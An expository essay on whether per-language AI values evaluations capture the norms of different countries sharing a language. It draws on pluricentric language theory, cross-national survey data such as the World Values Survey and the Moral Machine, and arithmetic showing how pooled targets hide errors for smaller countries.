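# Whose norms a language-level alignment evaluation represents

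## Pluricentric languages and what a language label leaves out

A language-level evaluation tests an AI model's values or safety and reports one result for each language. Developers and researchers use such tests to check whether a model that behaves acceptably in English also does so in Arabic, Hindi or Spanish. Suppose a model scores 80 out of 100 for "Portuguese", based on how often its answers agree with what Portuguese speakers find acceptable. Portuguese is an official language of Brazil, Portugal, Angola, Mozambique and several smaller states. Brazil has roughly twenty times as many inhabitants as Portugal. Angola and Mozambique each have more than thirty million, many of whom grew up with another language. A reader cannot tell from the score alone which of these countries supplied the norms, or whether the test's developers considered the question.

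### How a language-level score comes about

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a large body of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Predicting text well is not enough to make a model helpful or polite, so developers train it further. They pay or recruit people, called annotators, to label texts or rate a model's answers. In preference training, annotators compare answers to the same request and choose the better one, and the training then makes answers like the chosen one more likely. The annotators' ideas of what is rude or harmful can enter the model this way.

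A test of values also needs something to compare the model's answers with. One common choice is a values survey. The best known is the World Values Survey, which an international network of social scientists has run in waves since 1981. Interviewers ask a representative sample of adults in each participating country largely the same questions, such as how justifiable divorce is on a scale from one to ten. Other tests treat annotators' judgments as the correct answers. With either method, the people whose answers count as correct are the test's reference population. A region-aware evaluation records where its questions, judges and reference population come from and reports results by region. A language-level evaluation reports only the language, even though its contributors all live in particular regions.

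### One language, several standards

Linguists call a language pluricentric if it has several standard forms, usually tied to different countries, each with its own norms of correct use. They have studied such languages, including Portuguese, for some seventy years. The form that is standard in one country is a national variety, such as Austrian German or Mexican Spanish.

Western scholars usually trace the idea of pluricentric languages to the sociolinguist William Stewart. According to the handbook article *Pluricentric languages* (Norrby, Lindström and colleagues, 2020), Stewart distinguished in the 1960s between monocentric standardisation, where everyone accepts a single set of norms, and polycentric standardisation, where several sets exist at once. He also distinguished endonormative standards, which take their models of good usage from within the country, from exonormative standards,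 which take them from abroad.

In *The history of the theory of pluricentricity*, Muhr (2025) disputes that Stewart originated the idea. The German linguist Heinz Kloss had observed in 1952 that some Germanic languages serve more than one country, and Elise Riesel, an Austrian-born linguist working in the Soviet Union, wrote about "national varieties" soon afterwards. In 1967 Kloss warned against confusing a national variety with a dialect. A dialect is a regional or social form of a language, usually without a codified standard, whereas a national variety is the standard form in its country and has dialects of its own. Kloss later listed Portuguese, as used in Portugal and Brazil, as an example of a pluricentric language. He held that such varieties have equal rights because each is the language of administration in its own state.

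Most later work uses the definition from Michael Clyne's 1992 volume on seventeen languages, subtitled *Differing Norms in Different Nations*. Under this definition, a pluricentric language has several interacting centres, each with a national variety that has at least some codified norms of its own, set down in dictionaries, grammars and the like. Clyne remarked that pluricentric languages both unite and divide people, because speakers share a language but also identify with the distinctive features of their own country's variety. An international working group founded in 2010, to which Muhr belongs, has published 22 volumes on the subject, mostly about the less powerful varieties.

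### Dominant and non-dominant varieties

The equality that Kloss described is largely legal. Clyne found that in almost every pluricentric language, one or a few national varieties have higher status than the others. Linguists call these varieties dominant. A variety is more likely to be dominant if its country has a large population, economic and political power, or a claim to be the language's original homeland. Countries with dominant varieties also have more money to produce dictionaries and teach the language abroad.

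People in a dominant country often take their own variety for the language as a whole. This happens with Swedish, which is also an official language of Finland, where about 5% of the population speak it as a first language. Clyne, Norrby and Warren interviewed people in both countries. Norrby and colleagues report that 40% of the participants from Sweden said they knew nothing of the features of Finland Swedish, while only 3% of the Finland-Swedish participants said the same of the Swedish used in Sweden. A test-maker from a dominant country could therefore easily leave out the other countries without noticing.

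The asymmetry has developed differently in German, French and Spanish. Austria published a national dictionary in 1951, partly to mark its distance from Germany after the annexation of 1938 and the war, but Germany's variety has kept its prestige. *The Politics and Ideologies of Pluricentric German in L2 Teaching* (Ruck, 2020) describes a survey of 908 German speakers by the linguist Regula Schmidlin. Respondents from northern and central Germany were more loyal to their own national words than Austrians, Swiss or southern Germans were, and they tended to place the "best" German in northern Germany.

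French is even more centralised. A French-Canadian glossary appeared in 1880, but according to Muhr no other variety outside France had a dictionary before the early 1980s, and French government institutions still guard a single norm.

The new republics of Spanish America founded language academies from 1871. For more than a century, most of the academies' dictionaries listed local words as "barbarisms" to avoid. Muhr considers this attitude to have ended only in 2010, with the academies' joint dictionary of Americanisms. Norrby and colleagues count Spanish, with English, among the languages with no unquestioned leading variety. A "Spanish" score therefore has no obvious default country, whereas a "French" score very likely does.

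Portuguese has two strong centres, Brazil and Portugal, and a test-maker who distinguishes between them may still overlook the Portuguese-speaking African countries. Clyne noted in 1992 that Brazilians generally did not know the Portuguese of Portugal, and that speakers in both countries had never encountered the African varieties.

Arabic is an exception to the pattern of one powerful country and several weaker ones. In an essay in *Pluricentric Languages and Non-Dominant Varieties Worldwide*, Muhr describes about thirty national varieties, mostly uncodified, which many speakers regard as corrupt forms of Modern Standard Arabic. That standard has the prestige of the Quran and of pan-Arab unity, but people rarely use it in daily conversation. A test in Modern Standard Arabic may therefore look neutral between countries but be far from how people in any of them talk.

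### Whether the nation is the right unit

Some linguists, most of whom work on German, reject the assumption made so far that norms should be identified by country. They call German "pluriareal", meaning that its standard forms vary across overlapping regions that cross national borders.

Their main evidence is geographical. Much of the variation in German follows old dialect areas, and words that two countries share far outnumber words that belong to one. Austrians and Swiss both call the school-leaving examination *Matura*, while Germans call it *Abitur*. The total variation is also small. Ruck cites Schmidlin's estimate that differences between the national standards affect about 5% of the language. Elspaß and Niehaus (2014), in *The standardization of a modern pluriareal language*, add a political objection. If states make varieties, then the German of East Germany ceased to exist overnight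 on 3 October 1990, which they find odd. Their maps show that the division between the two German words for Saturday, *Samstag* and *Sonnabend*, closely resembles the map of Lutheran regions after 1648. They speculate that the words once marked membership of a social group, which would make the division an old religious boundary within a single national variety.

Defenders of the pluricentric account reply that their opponents are largely studying something other than the standard variety, which is the language of schools, courts and national media, and that these institutions are mostly national. Schmidlin's survey supports them on another point, since her respondents saw national borders as stronger boundaries than dialect lines. According to Ruck, the linguist Stefan Dollinger accepts that a standard is political but argues that a single standard for all German speakers would be just as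 political. Muhr points to Spanish America, where neighbouring countries also form a continuous area and nobody denies that they have national varieties. Muhr and Elspaß have long been on opposite sides of this dispute.

The debate between the pluricentric and pluriareal models has become somewhat less heated. Meer and Durgasingh's edited collection, *Pluricentricity and Pluriareality*, covers English, German and Dutch, and most of its chapters try to combine the two models. The Goethe-Institut, Germany's cultural institute, describes the national and regional norms of German as differing "statistically rather than categorically", which seems a fair reading of the evidence. Auer (2019), in *Some (critical) notes on the notion of pluricentricity*, still objects that pluricentricity treats languages and their ties to nation states as more fixed than they are.

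The country remains the practical unit for evaluating AI, because surveys sample by country and laws apply by country. But the pluriareal objection still holds, because a score for "Germany" can hide differences within Germany, just as a score for "German" hides how Austria differs from Germany.

### Language codes and locale codes

Software already uses locale codes to record a country along with a language. The language code *es* identifies only Spanish, while the locale code *es-MX* identifies Spanish in Mexico. Similarly, *pt-BR* and *pt-AO* identify Portuguese in Brazil and Angola, and *de-AT* identifies German in Austria. A code can also cover a larger region, as *es-419* does for Spanish in Latin America and the Caribbean. Programs use these codes to choose spellings, currencies, and date and number formats. For example, Mexicans write a decimal point where Spaniards write a comma.

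When a language code does not specify a country, software often fills one in. The Unicode Consortium's locale data, which most phones and computers use, expands *pt* to Brazil and *es* to Spain. These defaults are useful for formatting dates, but they are not evidence of whose opinions a dataset contains. Even a full locale code gives limited assurance, because a test labeled *es-MX* may consist of English questions translated into Mexican Spanish, with no Mexican having decided which answers are correct.

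### Norms of language and norms of conduct

The norms in a dictionary concern language, including spelling, grammar and vocabulary. Germans say *Sahne* for cream, Austrians *Obers* and the Swiss *Rahm*, and a model that picks the wrong word has made a mistake about usage. Evaluations of values concern norms of conduct, such as what counts as polite, what gives offence and what is morally wrong. A model could write perfect Brazilian Portuguese and still misjudge what Brazilians find insulting. People who share expectations about conduct form a normative community, whose boundaries may differ from those of a national variety.

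Pragmatics, the study of how people use language to ask, thank, apologise or refuse, connects the two kinds of norm. *A contrastive study of conventional indirectness in Spanish* (Márquez Reiter, 2002) compared requests in Spain and Uruguay. In both countries, speakers were more indirect the less well they knew the other person, but the Uruguayans were more tentative. They added more remarks, and more varied ones, around the request and used many more softening expressions within it. An annotator from Montevideo might well find a model's request brusque where one from Madrid would find it normal, although the study did not test that.

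Researchers on a Stockholm University project about Swedish filmed 1,300 short real-life exchanges at box offices and library desks in twelve municipalities, half of the material in Sweden and half in Finland. In a study of theatre box offices summarised by Norrby and colleagues, customers in Finland tended to ask first whether there were tickets for a play, and requested two only after the seller had confirmed it. Customers in Sweden preferred to make the whole request at once. Another study found that Finland-Swedish customers typically acknowledged good service with a word like "good", while customers in Sweden chose something closer to "super" or "brilliant", so comparing satisfaction in the two countries by wording alone would be misleading.

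Some differences are closer to what safety tests cover. In a study of joking between strangers, Americans usually avoided teasing about ethnicity and race, while Australians could find other subjects awkward. Clyne, Fernandez and Muhr (2003) asked Austrian-German married couples living outside the German-speaking countries how they thought they communicated. The Austrians focused more on blame and guilt than the Germans did. The study was small and exploratory, and it recorded what people believed about their own behaviour.

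Nationality is also only one of several influences. *What is in a greeting?*, a study of service encounters in Sweden and Finland, found that a speaker's choice of greeting depended on country, age, gender and role in the exchange.

Pluricentricity alone does not prove that moral norms differ between countries. The term describes how a language is standardised, and politics can drive that process even where usage differs only slightly, as with Serbian and Croatian after the break-up of Yugoslavia. People in countries with separate dictionaries may hold much the same views on divorce or respect for parents, while people who share one national standard may disagree sharply about both. Uruguayans and Spaniards phrase requests differently, which makes it reasonable to look for differences in what they think is right. Only direct measurement, such as a values survey that covers both countries,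 can establish whether those differences exist and how large they are.

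## How far social norms differ between countries that share a language

A single "Spanish" score would lose little if Mexicans, Argentines and Spaniards gave nearly the same answers about what is acceptable. Social scientists have asked people in dozens of countries the same questions and found that countries that share a language do differ, sometimes considerably, but usually less than people within any one country differ from each other.

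### Three sources of variation

Suppose that researchers ask people in many countries how acceptable something is, on a scale from one to ten. Statisticians measure the spread of the answers by their variance, which is the average squared distance from the overall mean. If each country has only one language, they can split the variance into three parts that add up exactly:

total variance = variance between languages + variance between countries within a language + variance between people within a country

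Variation between languages reflects how far each language's average is from the overall average. Variation between countries that share a language reflects how far each country's average is from the average for its language. The remaining variation comes from disagreement among people in the same country.

The following numbers are invented. Two languages each have two countries, and the same number of people answer in every country.

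| Language | Country | Country average | Language average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | 4 | 5 |
| A | A2 | 6 | 5 |
| B | B1 | 6 | 7 |
| B | B2 | 8 | 7 |

The overall average is 6. Both language averages lie one point from it, so the variance between languages is 1. Every country average lies one point from the average for its language, so the variance between countries within a language is also 1. If the variance among people within each country is 8, individual answers typically lie nearly three points from their country's average, and the total variance is 10. Differences between languages account for 10% of the total, differences between countries within a language for another 10%, and differences among people within countries for 80%.

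A language-level evaluation with these averages as its targets would give a model full marks for answering 5 in language A, although neither A1 nor A2 averages 5. If the model had to choose between "acceptable" and "unacceptable", its answer would match A1's, because 5 is below the scale's midpoint of 5.5, and most people in A2 might well disagree.

Even a share of 10% corresponds here to a gap of two points between A1 and A2. If the answers roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from A2 will be more accepting than a randomly chosen person from A1 about 69% of the time. Nationality is therefore a poor guide to what an individual thinks, even where it is a good guide to which view prevails in a country.

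Most language-level evaluations also lose the disagreement within each country, because they compare the model with a single number per question. A percentage preserves some of that disagreement. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025), which compares language models with values surveys, describes each population by the share of respondents who take the affirmative side of each question. A share of 60% shows that there is a large minority, but not who belongs to it.

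Some countries use several languages, which complicates comparisons between countries that share one. The seventh wave of the World Values Survey offered its questionnaire in six languages in India, in English and French in Canada, and in Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba in Nigeria, according to the country list in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025). Researchers need to know every respondent's language and country to separate the effects of the two.

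### Everyday behaviour

The Global Study of Everyday Norms covered ordinary conduct, whereas values surveys mostly cover contentious subjects such as abortion and divorce. Between July 2023 and May 2024, 25,422 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate behaviours such as eating, arguing, flirting or using a mobile phone are in settings such as a library, a bus or a funeral. Each participant rated a random selection from 150 scenarios, which combined 15 behaviours with 10 situations. The researchers coded the answers from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate).

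*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* reports a great deal of agreement between societies. People in different societies largely found the same scenarios most inappropriate, and ratings varied far more between situations than between societies. People also agreed about what makes a behaviour objectionable. For example, when the researchers divided the societies into two halves by moral outlook, how often people called each scenario vulgar in one half correlated at 0.96 with how often they did in the other.

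The remaining differences are related to what the researchers call "individualistic morality", which means giving more weight to care, fairness and liberty than to loyalty, authority and purity. They scored each society by asking participants to choose between wrongs, such as causing someone pain and being disloyal to one's kin. Scores ran from −1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden. Ratings were on average 0.28 points more permissive for each additional point of individualistic morality, so the gap between Ethiopia and Sweden corresponds to about 0.9 points on a scale five points wide. People in more individualistic societies were especially tolerant of behaviour that others consider vulgar, but less so of behaviour that inconveniences other people. The pattern persisted when the researchers controlled for how closely related the societies' languages are, which suggests that it is not simply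 a difference between language groups.

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) used the survey to check estimates by language models. Its figures imply that, for a typical scenario, the standard deviation between societies is a little over half a point. That is about as large as the biggest average change in any behaviour over the previous two decades, a 0.56-point rise in the acceptability of crying. But a society's average for one scenario typically rests on only 54 ratings, and about a fifth of the variance between the averages is sampling noise, so a small gap between two countries could easily be due to chance.

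The participants were also not representative of their countries. On average, 70% of a society's sample were students, and the mean age was 28. If students around the world resemble one another more than their parents do, the survey understates the differences between countries. However, society averages for belief in God correlated at 0.85 with those from nationally representative surveys, so the samples seem to preserve the broad contrasts.

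### Arabic: one questionnaire, several countries

In the same survey, participants in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered an identical Arabic questionnaire, so translation cannot explain differences in their ratings.

Even the list of questions varied between Arabic-speaking countries. In Saudi Arabia the researchers left out the questions on kissing, and in Kuwait those on kissing and flirting, to satisfy local ethics reviewers. An "Arabic" average for kissing in a public park would therefore exclude two societies where people are probably among the most disapproving. The average would look more permissive than it should, and readers could not tell why from the figure alone.

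The World Values Survey has used an Arabic questionnaire in Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon, Libya and Morocco, among other countries. The Arab Opinion Index, run by the Arab Center for Research and Policy Studies, asks about politics, religion and society across the region. *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2026) combines the two sources into 864 questions and 1.53 million responses from 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa, including Iran and Turkey. It keeps a separate average for each country and question, so Moroccan and Iraqi answers can be compared, which a single average for Arabic would not allow.

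Differences in national law are another reason to treat Arabic-speaking countries separately. Tunisia banned polygamy in 1956, while a man in Saudi Arabia may still have up to four wives. The law is an imperfect guide to opinion, but if someone asks in Arabic whether it is acceptable to take a second wife, the answer should depend on the country.

### Spanish, French and English in the Moral Machine

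The broadest comparison of countries that share a European language comes from *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018). Visitors to a website saw accidents in which a self-driving car's brakes had failed and someone had to die. They chose who should survive, for example an elderly passenger or a child crossing the road against the signal. About 2.3 million people made almost 40 million such decisions, in ten languages.

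The researchers estimated nine preferences for each of 130 countries, including how strongly people favoured the young over the old, the many over the few and law-abiding pedestrians over jaywalkers. An algorithm then grouped countries with similar preferences into three large clusters, which the researchers called Western, Eastern and Southern.

This division splits the Spanish-speaking countries. Spain is in the Western cluster, with Portugal and other European countries, while the Latin American countries form their own group within the Southern cluster. Compared with the other two clusters, people in the Southern countries had a much stronger preference for sparing the young and people of high social status, and a much weaker one for sparing humans over pets. They also more strongly favoured women and the physically fit. These are cluster averages, so they do not give the exact gap between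 Spain and, say, Colombia. Still, they make a single target for all Spanish-speaking countries hard to defend on these questions, though one for Latin America would be more reasonable.

The French-speaking world looks more cohesive. France fell into the Southern cluster with its overseas territories and some other places once under French rule. Canada fell into the Western cluster, but only about a fifth of Canadians have French as their first language, so the national result is weak evidence about Quebec. The Southern cluster also includes Latin America, so a shared language cannot fully explain it.

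Several English-speaking and Commonwealth countries formed a group within the Western cluster, which suggests that a common target might work tolerably well for countries such as Britain and Australia. It would work less well for Nigeria, where English is the official language. The British magazine Prospect reported that the United Kingdom ranked 10th for the preference to spare the physically fit, and Nigeria 117th. Countries with nearly equal scores can be many places apart, but a gap of more than a hundred places is unlikely to be trivial.

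Some of the differences correlate with countries' economic and legal conditions. Awad and colleagues found that people in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of jaywalkers, and that people in countries with greater economic inequality treated high-status and low-status characters more differently. English-speaking countries include some of the world's richest and poorest, so norms that depend on wealth or institutions probably vary among them despite their shared language.

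Visitors to the website chose to take part, and they were probably younger and more interested in technology than their compatriots. The results still fit with other evidence, because countries that differed more from the United States in the World Values Survey also tended to differ more from it in their Moral Machine preferences, with a correlation of 0.49. Another limitation is that dilemmas about runaway cars have little in common with the advice people usually want from a chatbot.

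### Disagreement within countries

The strongest reason to doubt that country labels would fix the problem is how much people within a country disagree. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, analysed three survey datasets, the largest of which covered nearly 85,000 people in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. People nearly everywhere gave high importance to values linked with autonomy, competence and close relationships. Only conformity seemed to be both shared within countries and different between them. Fischer and Schwartz concluded that their results refute strong claims that culture determines values.

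Similarly, an estimated 80 to 85% of the variation in work-related values lies within countries. Dividing each country into familiar demographic groups would explain only part of it. Ethnicity, for example, accounts for just 1 to 2% of the variation in answers to the World Values Survey. Among the nearly half a million Moral Machine users who gave personal details, all nine average preferences had the same direction for men and women, rich and poor, and religious and secular people, though their strength differed slightly. Much of the disagreement is evidently between demographically similar people.

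*On Nationology*, an essay based on World Values Survey data, defends the nation as a unit of analysis, mainly by arguing that culture is by definition collective, so variation among individuals is the wrong test. It compares a national culture to a gravitational field, which pulls individuals and subcultures towards a centre without bringing them all to the same place. Averaging many answers removes random variation and makes the centre visible. This is a good reason to take national averages seriously, since they can be stable and distinct even where individuals vary widely, but it is a less persuasive reason to disregard that variation. When 45% of a country's people think divorce is wrong and 55% do not, the minority is not random noise, and a model that reports only the majority view misdescribes the country.

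How much the country matters also depends on the subject. *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”* (2025) compares 243 World Values Survey questions by the share of variance that lies between countries. That share was relatively high for religion, sexuality, trust and attitudes to outsiders, and lower for economic values, science and the qualities children should learn. Religion, sexuality and hostility to outsiders are also prominent in AI safety tests, so these tests may be more sensitive to the choice of country than the average for all values would suggest.

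### Norms that follow the language

A language-level score would make more sense if norms followed language more closely than borders. Personal values do differ somewhat between language groups. Ng, Woo and colleagues (2016), in *Examining Variability in Values Attributed to Culture*, sorted 144,857 workers into 31 language groups, which accounted for 7 to 17% of the variance in personal values. The same groups accounted for 3 to 12% of the variance in personality traits, which few people would attribute mainly to culture. But the researchers did not separate the countries within each group, so they could not distinguish the effect of language from that of country.

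Switzerland offers one way to separate the effects of language from those of country, because the boundary between French and German runs through some cantons, where people on either side live under the same federal and cantonal laws. In national referendums, French-speaking communities near the boundary have tended to support more generous social insurance than their German-speaking neighbours. This is good evidence that norms can differ within a country along a language line, but it does not prove that the French language itself produces the difference, since the two communities also have different newspapers, television and schools.

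Experiments with bilinguals come closer to isolating the effect of language, because researchers can randomly assign the language each participant uses. In one well-known result, people are more willing to sacrifice one person to save five when they read the dilemma in a foreign language than in their native one. But the effect appears with various pairs of languages, so it probably has more to do with the emotional distance of a foreign language than with the norms of a particular language.

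Moral Machine users could make their choices from pictures alone, which allowed another check. Awad and colleagues analysed only the users who had not opened the written descriptions and found the same three clusters. The wording of the dilemmas in different languages therefore cannot have created the clusters. Language could still have contributed more slowly, through the books, films and conversations that people grow up with.

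### How large the differences within a language are

No published study appears to have divided the variance in values into the three parts described above. The nearest estimate comes from Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*. They placed the world's languages on a family tree and calculated how closely related the languages of each pair of countries are, weighted by the number of speakers. This relatedness explained about 50% of the variation between countries on one broad scale in the World Values Survey, which runs from traditional to secular values, and about 80% on another, which contrasts concern for survival with self-expression.

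Those figures support language-level scores more than the Moral Machine results do. Claessens and colleagues attribute such similarities to shared ancestry, including the colonial ties through which European settlers took their institutions and values to the Americas. But countries can have related languages without sharing one. Spanish and Portuguese are closely related, so a resemblance between Spain and Portugal also counts towards the 50% or 80%.

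A rough estimate of the size of these differences is still possible. If 15 to 20% of all variation in values lies between countries, and language relatedness explains between half and four-fifths of that, the between-country variation it leaves unexplained is 3 to 10% of the total. If individual answers on a ten-point question have a standard deviation of 2.5, two countries that share a language would typically differ by about 0.5 to 0.9 points, with larger gaps on subjects such as religion and sexuality. This estimate combines results from different surveys and kinds of values, so it cannot replace a direct measurement. The World Values Survey would allow a better estimate, at least for Spanish, because its seventh wave used Spanish questionnaires in Argentina, Bolivia, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador, Guatemala, Mexico and Nicaragua.

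## How answers from many countries become one target per language

A test that reports one score for Spanish needs one set of correct answers for Spanish, even when its data come separately from Mexico, Argentina and Spain. A common solution is a pooled target, which is the average of the answers from several countries that share a language. The average determines how much each country's norms count. Averaging also makes models look closer to people than they are, for purely arithmetical reasons.

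### The Moral Machine in 107 languages

In *Multilingual Trolley Problems for Language Models*, Jin, Levine and colleagues (2024) turned the Moral Machine's dilemmas about self-driving cars into MultiTP, a test for language models. They wrote 460 short dilemmas, translated them into 106 other languages with Google Translate, and gave them to 19 models. They then compared the models' answers with the Moral Machine's human judgments from 130 countries.

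The dilemmas test six preferences. The share of dilemmas in which a model spares humans rather than pets gives one number between 0 and 1, and the test produces similar numbers for women over men, the fit over the unfit, high over low social status, the young over the old, and more lives over fewer. Together they form the model's preference vector:

p = (species, gender, fitness, status, age, number)

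A value of 1 for species means that the model always spares the humans, and 0.5 means that it has no preference. Jin and colleagues also list a vector of human averages: 0.79 for species, 0.56 for gender, 0.58 for fitness, 0.67 for status, and 0.75 for both age and number.

The misalignment score is the straight-line distance between the two vectors. To calculate it, one subtracts the human value from the model's value for each preference, squares the six differences, adds them up and takes the square root. A score of 0 means the vectors are identical, and the largest possible score is √6, or about 2.45. A gap of about 25 percentage points on every preference would produce a score of 0.6.

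The best model overall was Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024. It scored 0.38 in Chinese, 0.51 in Hindi, 0.54 in Arabic, 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish. Its scores were similar in languages with fewer speakers, such as Luxembourgish (0.37) and Catalan (0.59), and most models' scores did not correlate significantly with the number of speakers. Jin and colleagues also averaged each model's scores across languages, weighting each language by its speakers worldwide. These global scores ranged from 0.55 for Llama 3.1 70B to 1.45 for GPT-4o Mini. Researchers still use the method, though developers have since replaced these models.

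A low score is weaker evidence of alignment than it appears, because a model that tossed a coin in every dilemma would have a value of 0.5 for all six preferences, putting it only about 0.50 from the human averages above. That is slightly better than the best model's global score, although the comparison is rough. GPT-4o Mini did badly mostly because it nearly always chose the same way, whereas people disagree, which makes their averages moderate.

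Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, used the same distance to test a way of steering models towards a country's values, and they note that less extreme answers score better on this distance. Their method reduced the distance between a small model, Phi-3.5-mini, and the human vectors from 0.64 to 0.57. But the correlation between the model's preferences and people's was still negative, at −0.35, so the model tended to give most weight to the considerations that people weighed least. Pooling countries tends to make a target even more moderate, which further favours models that hedge.

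### People by country, models by language

The Moral Machine recorded which country its visitors were in, but the models' answers vary by language, so Jin and colleagues needed a table linking countries to languages. They compiled each country's main languages by hand from Wikipedia and list them in their appendix. For example, the list gives only Italian for Italy, but Dutch, French and German for Belgium.

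For a country with several languages, the paper proposes averaging the model's scores in those languages, weighted by the number of first-language speakers. If the model scores 0.4 in the first language of 60% of the population and 0.6 in that of the other 40%, the country's score is 0.48. The main analysis does not use this mapping, which the appendix offers tentatively to researchers who want results by country.

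These weights account for countries with several languages, but not for differences between countries that share a language. The appendix lists Spanish as the only language of 18 countries, including Argentina, Mexico, Spain and Equatorial Guinea, so the proposed formula gives all 18 the same score. A world map coloured by these scores looks like country-level evidence but cannot show any difference between Mexico and Spain, although the Moral Machine study placed Spaniards and Latin Americans in different clusters. Jin and colleagues also do not state how they combine the countries' vectors into the human vector for a language, so readers cannot tell whether Mexico counts for more than Uruguay in the Spanish target.

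The mapping is also crude within some countries. It lists only English for Ghana and Rwanda, where most people grow up speaking something else. For Ethiopia, it lists only Oromo, which is not among the 107 languages in the test.

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that automatic translation does not distinguish American from British English, or the Spanish of Spain from that of Mexico, and they suggest that dialect support would make conclusions about countries more reliable. Dialect support would improve the prompts but not the targets, which researchers can already improve without new tools. The Moral Machine data contain a separate vector for each of the 130 countries, so anyone could compare a model's Spanish answers with Mexico's vector and with Spain's.

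Dao-Sy and colleagues use one human vector per country. They test 20 countries, each in its own language, and weight them equally in the overall result. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) instead measures each model's distance from a single vector for all the Moral Machine's participants, so its target omits even the differences between languages.

### Why one answer cannot fit two countries

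Suppose that countries A and B share a language, and that a model receives a question in this language with no mention of a country. It gives the same answers whether the user lives in A or in B. Call the model's vector m and the countries' vectors a and b, and write d for the distance between two vectors. A detour through m cannot be shorter than the direct route from a to b, so

d(m, a) + d(m, b) ≥ d(a, b)

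The triangle inequality implies that the model must be at least half the gap between the two countries away from one of them. If countries A and B are 0.4 apart, a model can be 0.2 from each, or it can match A exactly and be 0.4 from B, but it cannot be within 0.1 of both. Better training does not help as long as the model gives the same answer for both countries. Giving percentages instead of choosing a side does not help either, because one set of percentages is still a single point.

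Two countries that share a language typically differ by 0.5 to 0.9 points on a ten-point question, according to the rough estimate in the previous section, so any single answer would be at least 0.25 to 0.45 points from one of them. This error is modest for most purposes, though it would be larger for questions about religion and sexuality. To avoid it, the model needs to be given the country, or its response can include a note that the answer depends on the country.

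### Why pooling makes the error look smaller

A pooled target t is a weighted average of the countries' vectors. If A has weight w and B has the remaining weight, then t = w·a + (1 − w)·b, and the model's error against the pooled target is the same weighted average of its errors against the two countries:

m − t = w·(m − a) + (1 − w)·(m − b)

Errors in opposite directions partly cancel when added, so the combined error cannot be longer than the weighted average of the separate ones:

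d(m, t) ≤ w·d(m, a) + (1 − w)·d(m, b)

The distance to a pooled target is therefore never more than the weighted average of the distances to the individual countries. With two countries, these values are equal if the model errs in the same direction for both, for example by being too permissive. Pooling reduces the distance most when the model is too permissive for one country and too strict for the other.

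With squared distances, it is possible to say exactly how much error disappears:

average squared distance to the countries = squared distance to the pooled target + variance between the countries

The last term is the variance between countries within a language, from the previous section. It depends only on people's answers, so it is the same for every model. Ranking models by squared distance to the pooled target therefore gives the same order as ranking them by average squared distance to the countries. This is a point in favour of pooling, and it means pooling does less harm when choosing between two models than when judging whether either is good enough. But neither ranking shows which country a model fits badly.

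In an invented example, country A has 95% of a language's speakers, and 40% of its people agree that divorce is justifiable. Country B has the other 5% of speakers, and 80% of its people agree. Weighted by speakers, the pooled target is 0.95 × 40 + 0.05 × 80 = 42%. A model that estimates 42% gets a perfect score, even though its estimate is 2 points off for A and 38 points off for B.

With equal weights, the pooled target is 60%, and a model that estimates 60% gets a perfect score even though it is 20 points off for both countries. People in A who relied on that estimate would also wrongly conclude that most people in their country accept divorce.

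The table compares possible answers by how far they are from each country, in percentage points.

| Model's answer | Error for A | Error for B | Average error, weighted by speakers | Average error, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 40 | 2 | 20 |
| 42% | 2 | 38 | 3.8 | 20 |
| 60% | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 80% | 40 | 0 | 38 | 20 |

Measuring the countries separately and then averaging the errors can still leave B's answer with no influence. Weighted by speakers, the average error is lowest at 40%, which is A's answer. If errors are plain, unsquared distances, the best answer is always that of any country with more than half the weight. Brazil has well over half of all Portuguese speakers, so a developer who minimised this average would match Brazil exactly and ignore Portugal, Angola and Mozambique. Equal weights have a different weakness here, since they give the same average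 error to every answer between 40% and 80%.

Some tests lose even more information. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) compares models against a single majority-vote answer per language. In the example, most speakers overall would vote against divorce, and the target would not show that four-fifths of B disagreed.

### The same answers against three kinds of target

In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale measured the same model answers against three targets: individual countries, all speakers of a language pooled together, and all participants in the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. They tested three of Google's Gemma 2 models and three OpenAI models, the newest being GPT-4o, in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese.

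Their prompts asked the model to imagine a researcher interviewing ten representative citizens about one of 35 topics, such as abortion or bribery, and to summarise what each person said. No prompt named a country. An older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, labelled each imaginary opinion as for or against, and the share in favour became the tested model's estimate of public support. The researchers checked how closely the tested model's ranking of topics by support matched the real population's. A correlation of 1 would mean the rankings were identical, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

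They call a model US-centric in a language if its answers fit the United States better than the country or countries where people speak that language natively. All six models were US-centric in English, five in Dutch, three in Danish and none in Portuguese. The amount of available training text may explain some of this, since Portuguese has far more speakers than Danish or Dutch. It cannot explain all of it, because more models were US-centric in Dutch than in Danish, even though Dutch has several times as many speakers.

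The English results depend on which groups are compared. Among the English-speaking countries examined, the OpenAI models fit the United States best, but the Gemma models fit Canada best. A model can therefore lean towards the United States relative to other English speakers as a whole and still fit another country better.

Self-consistency mattered more for alignment than any of the models' language skills. Rystrøm and colleagues measured it by asking about the same topics in different words and correlating the answers. Its coefficient in their statistical model was 0.62, so a model with 0.1 more self-consistency would be expected to have about 0.06 higher alignment, a considerable difference when the best alignment in the study was around 0.4. Repeated samples from the human survey data correlated with each other at 0.66 to 0.84. The models were less consistent than that, particularly outside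 English.

A low score for Danish may therefore mean that the model's answers are erratic, not that they follow another country's norms. The comparison between American and local values is less affected, because it uses the same answers for both targets and noise tends to lower both correlations.

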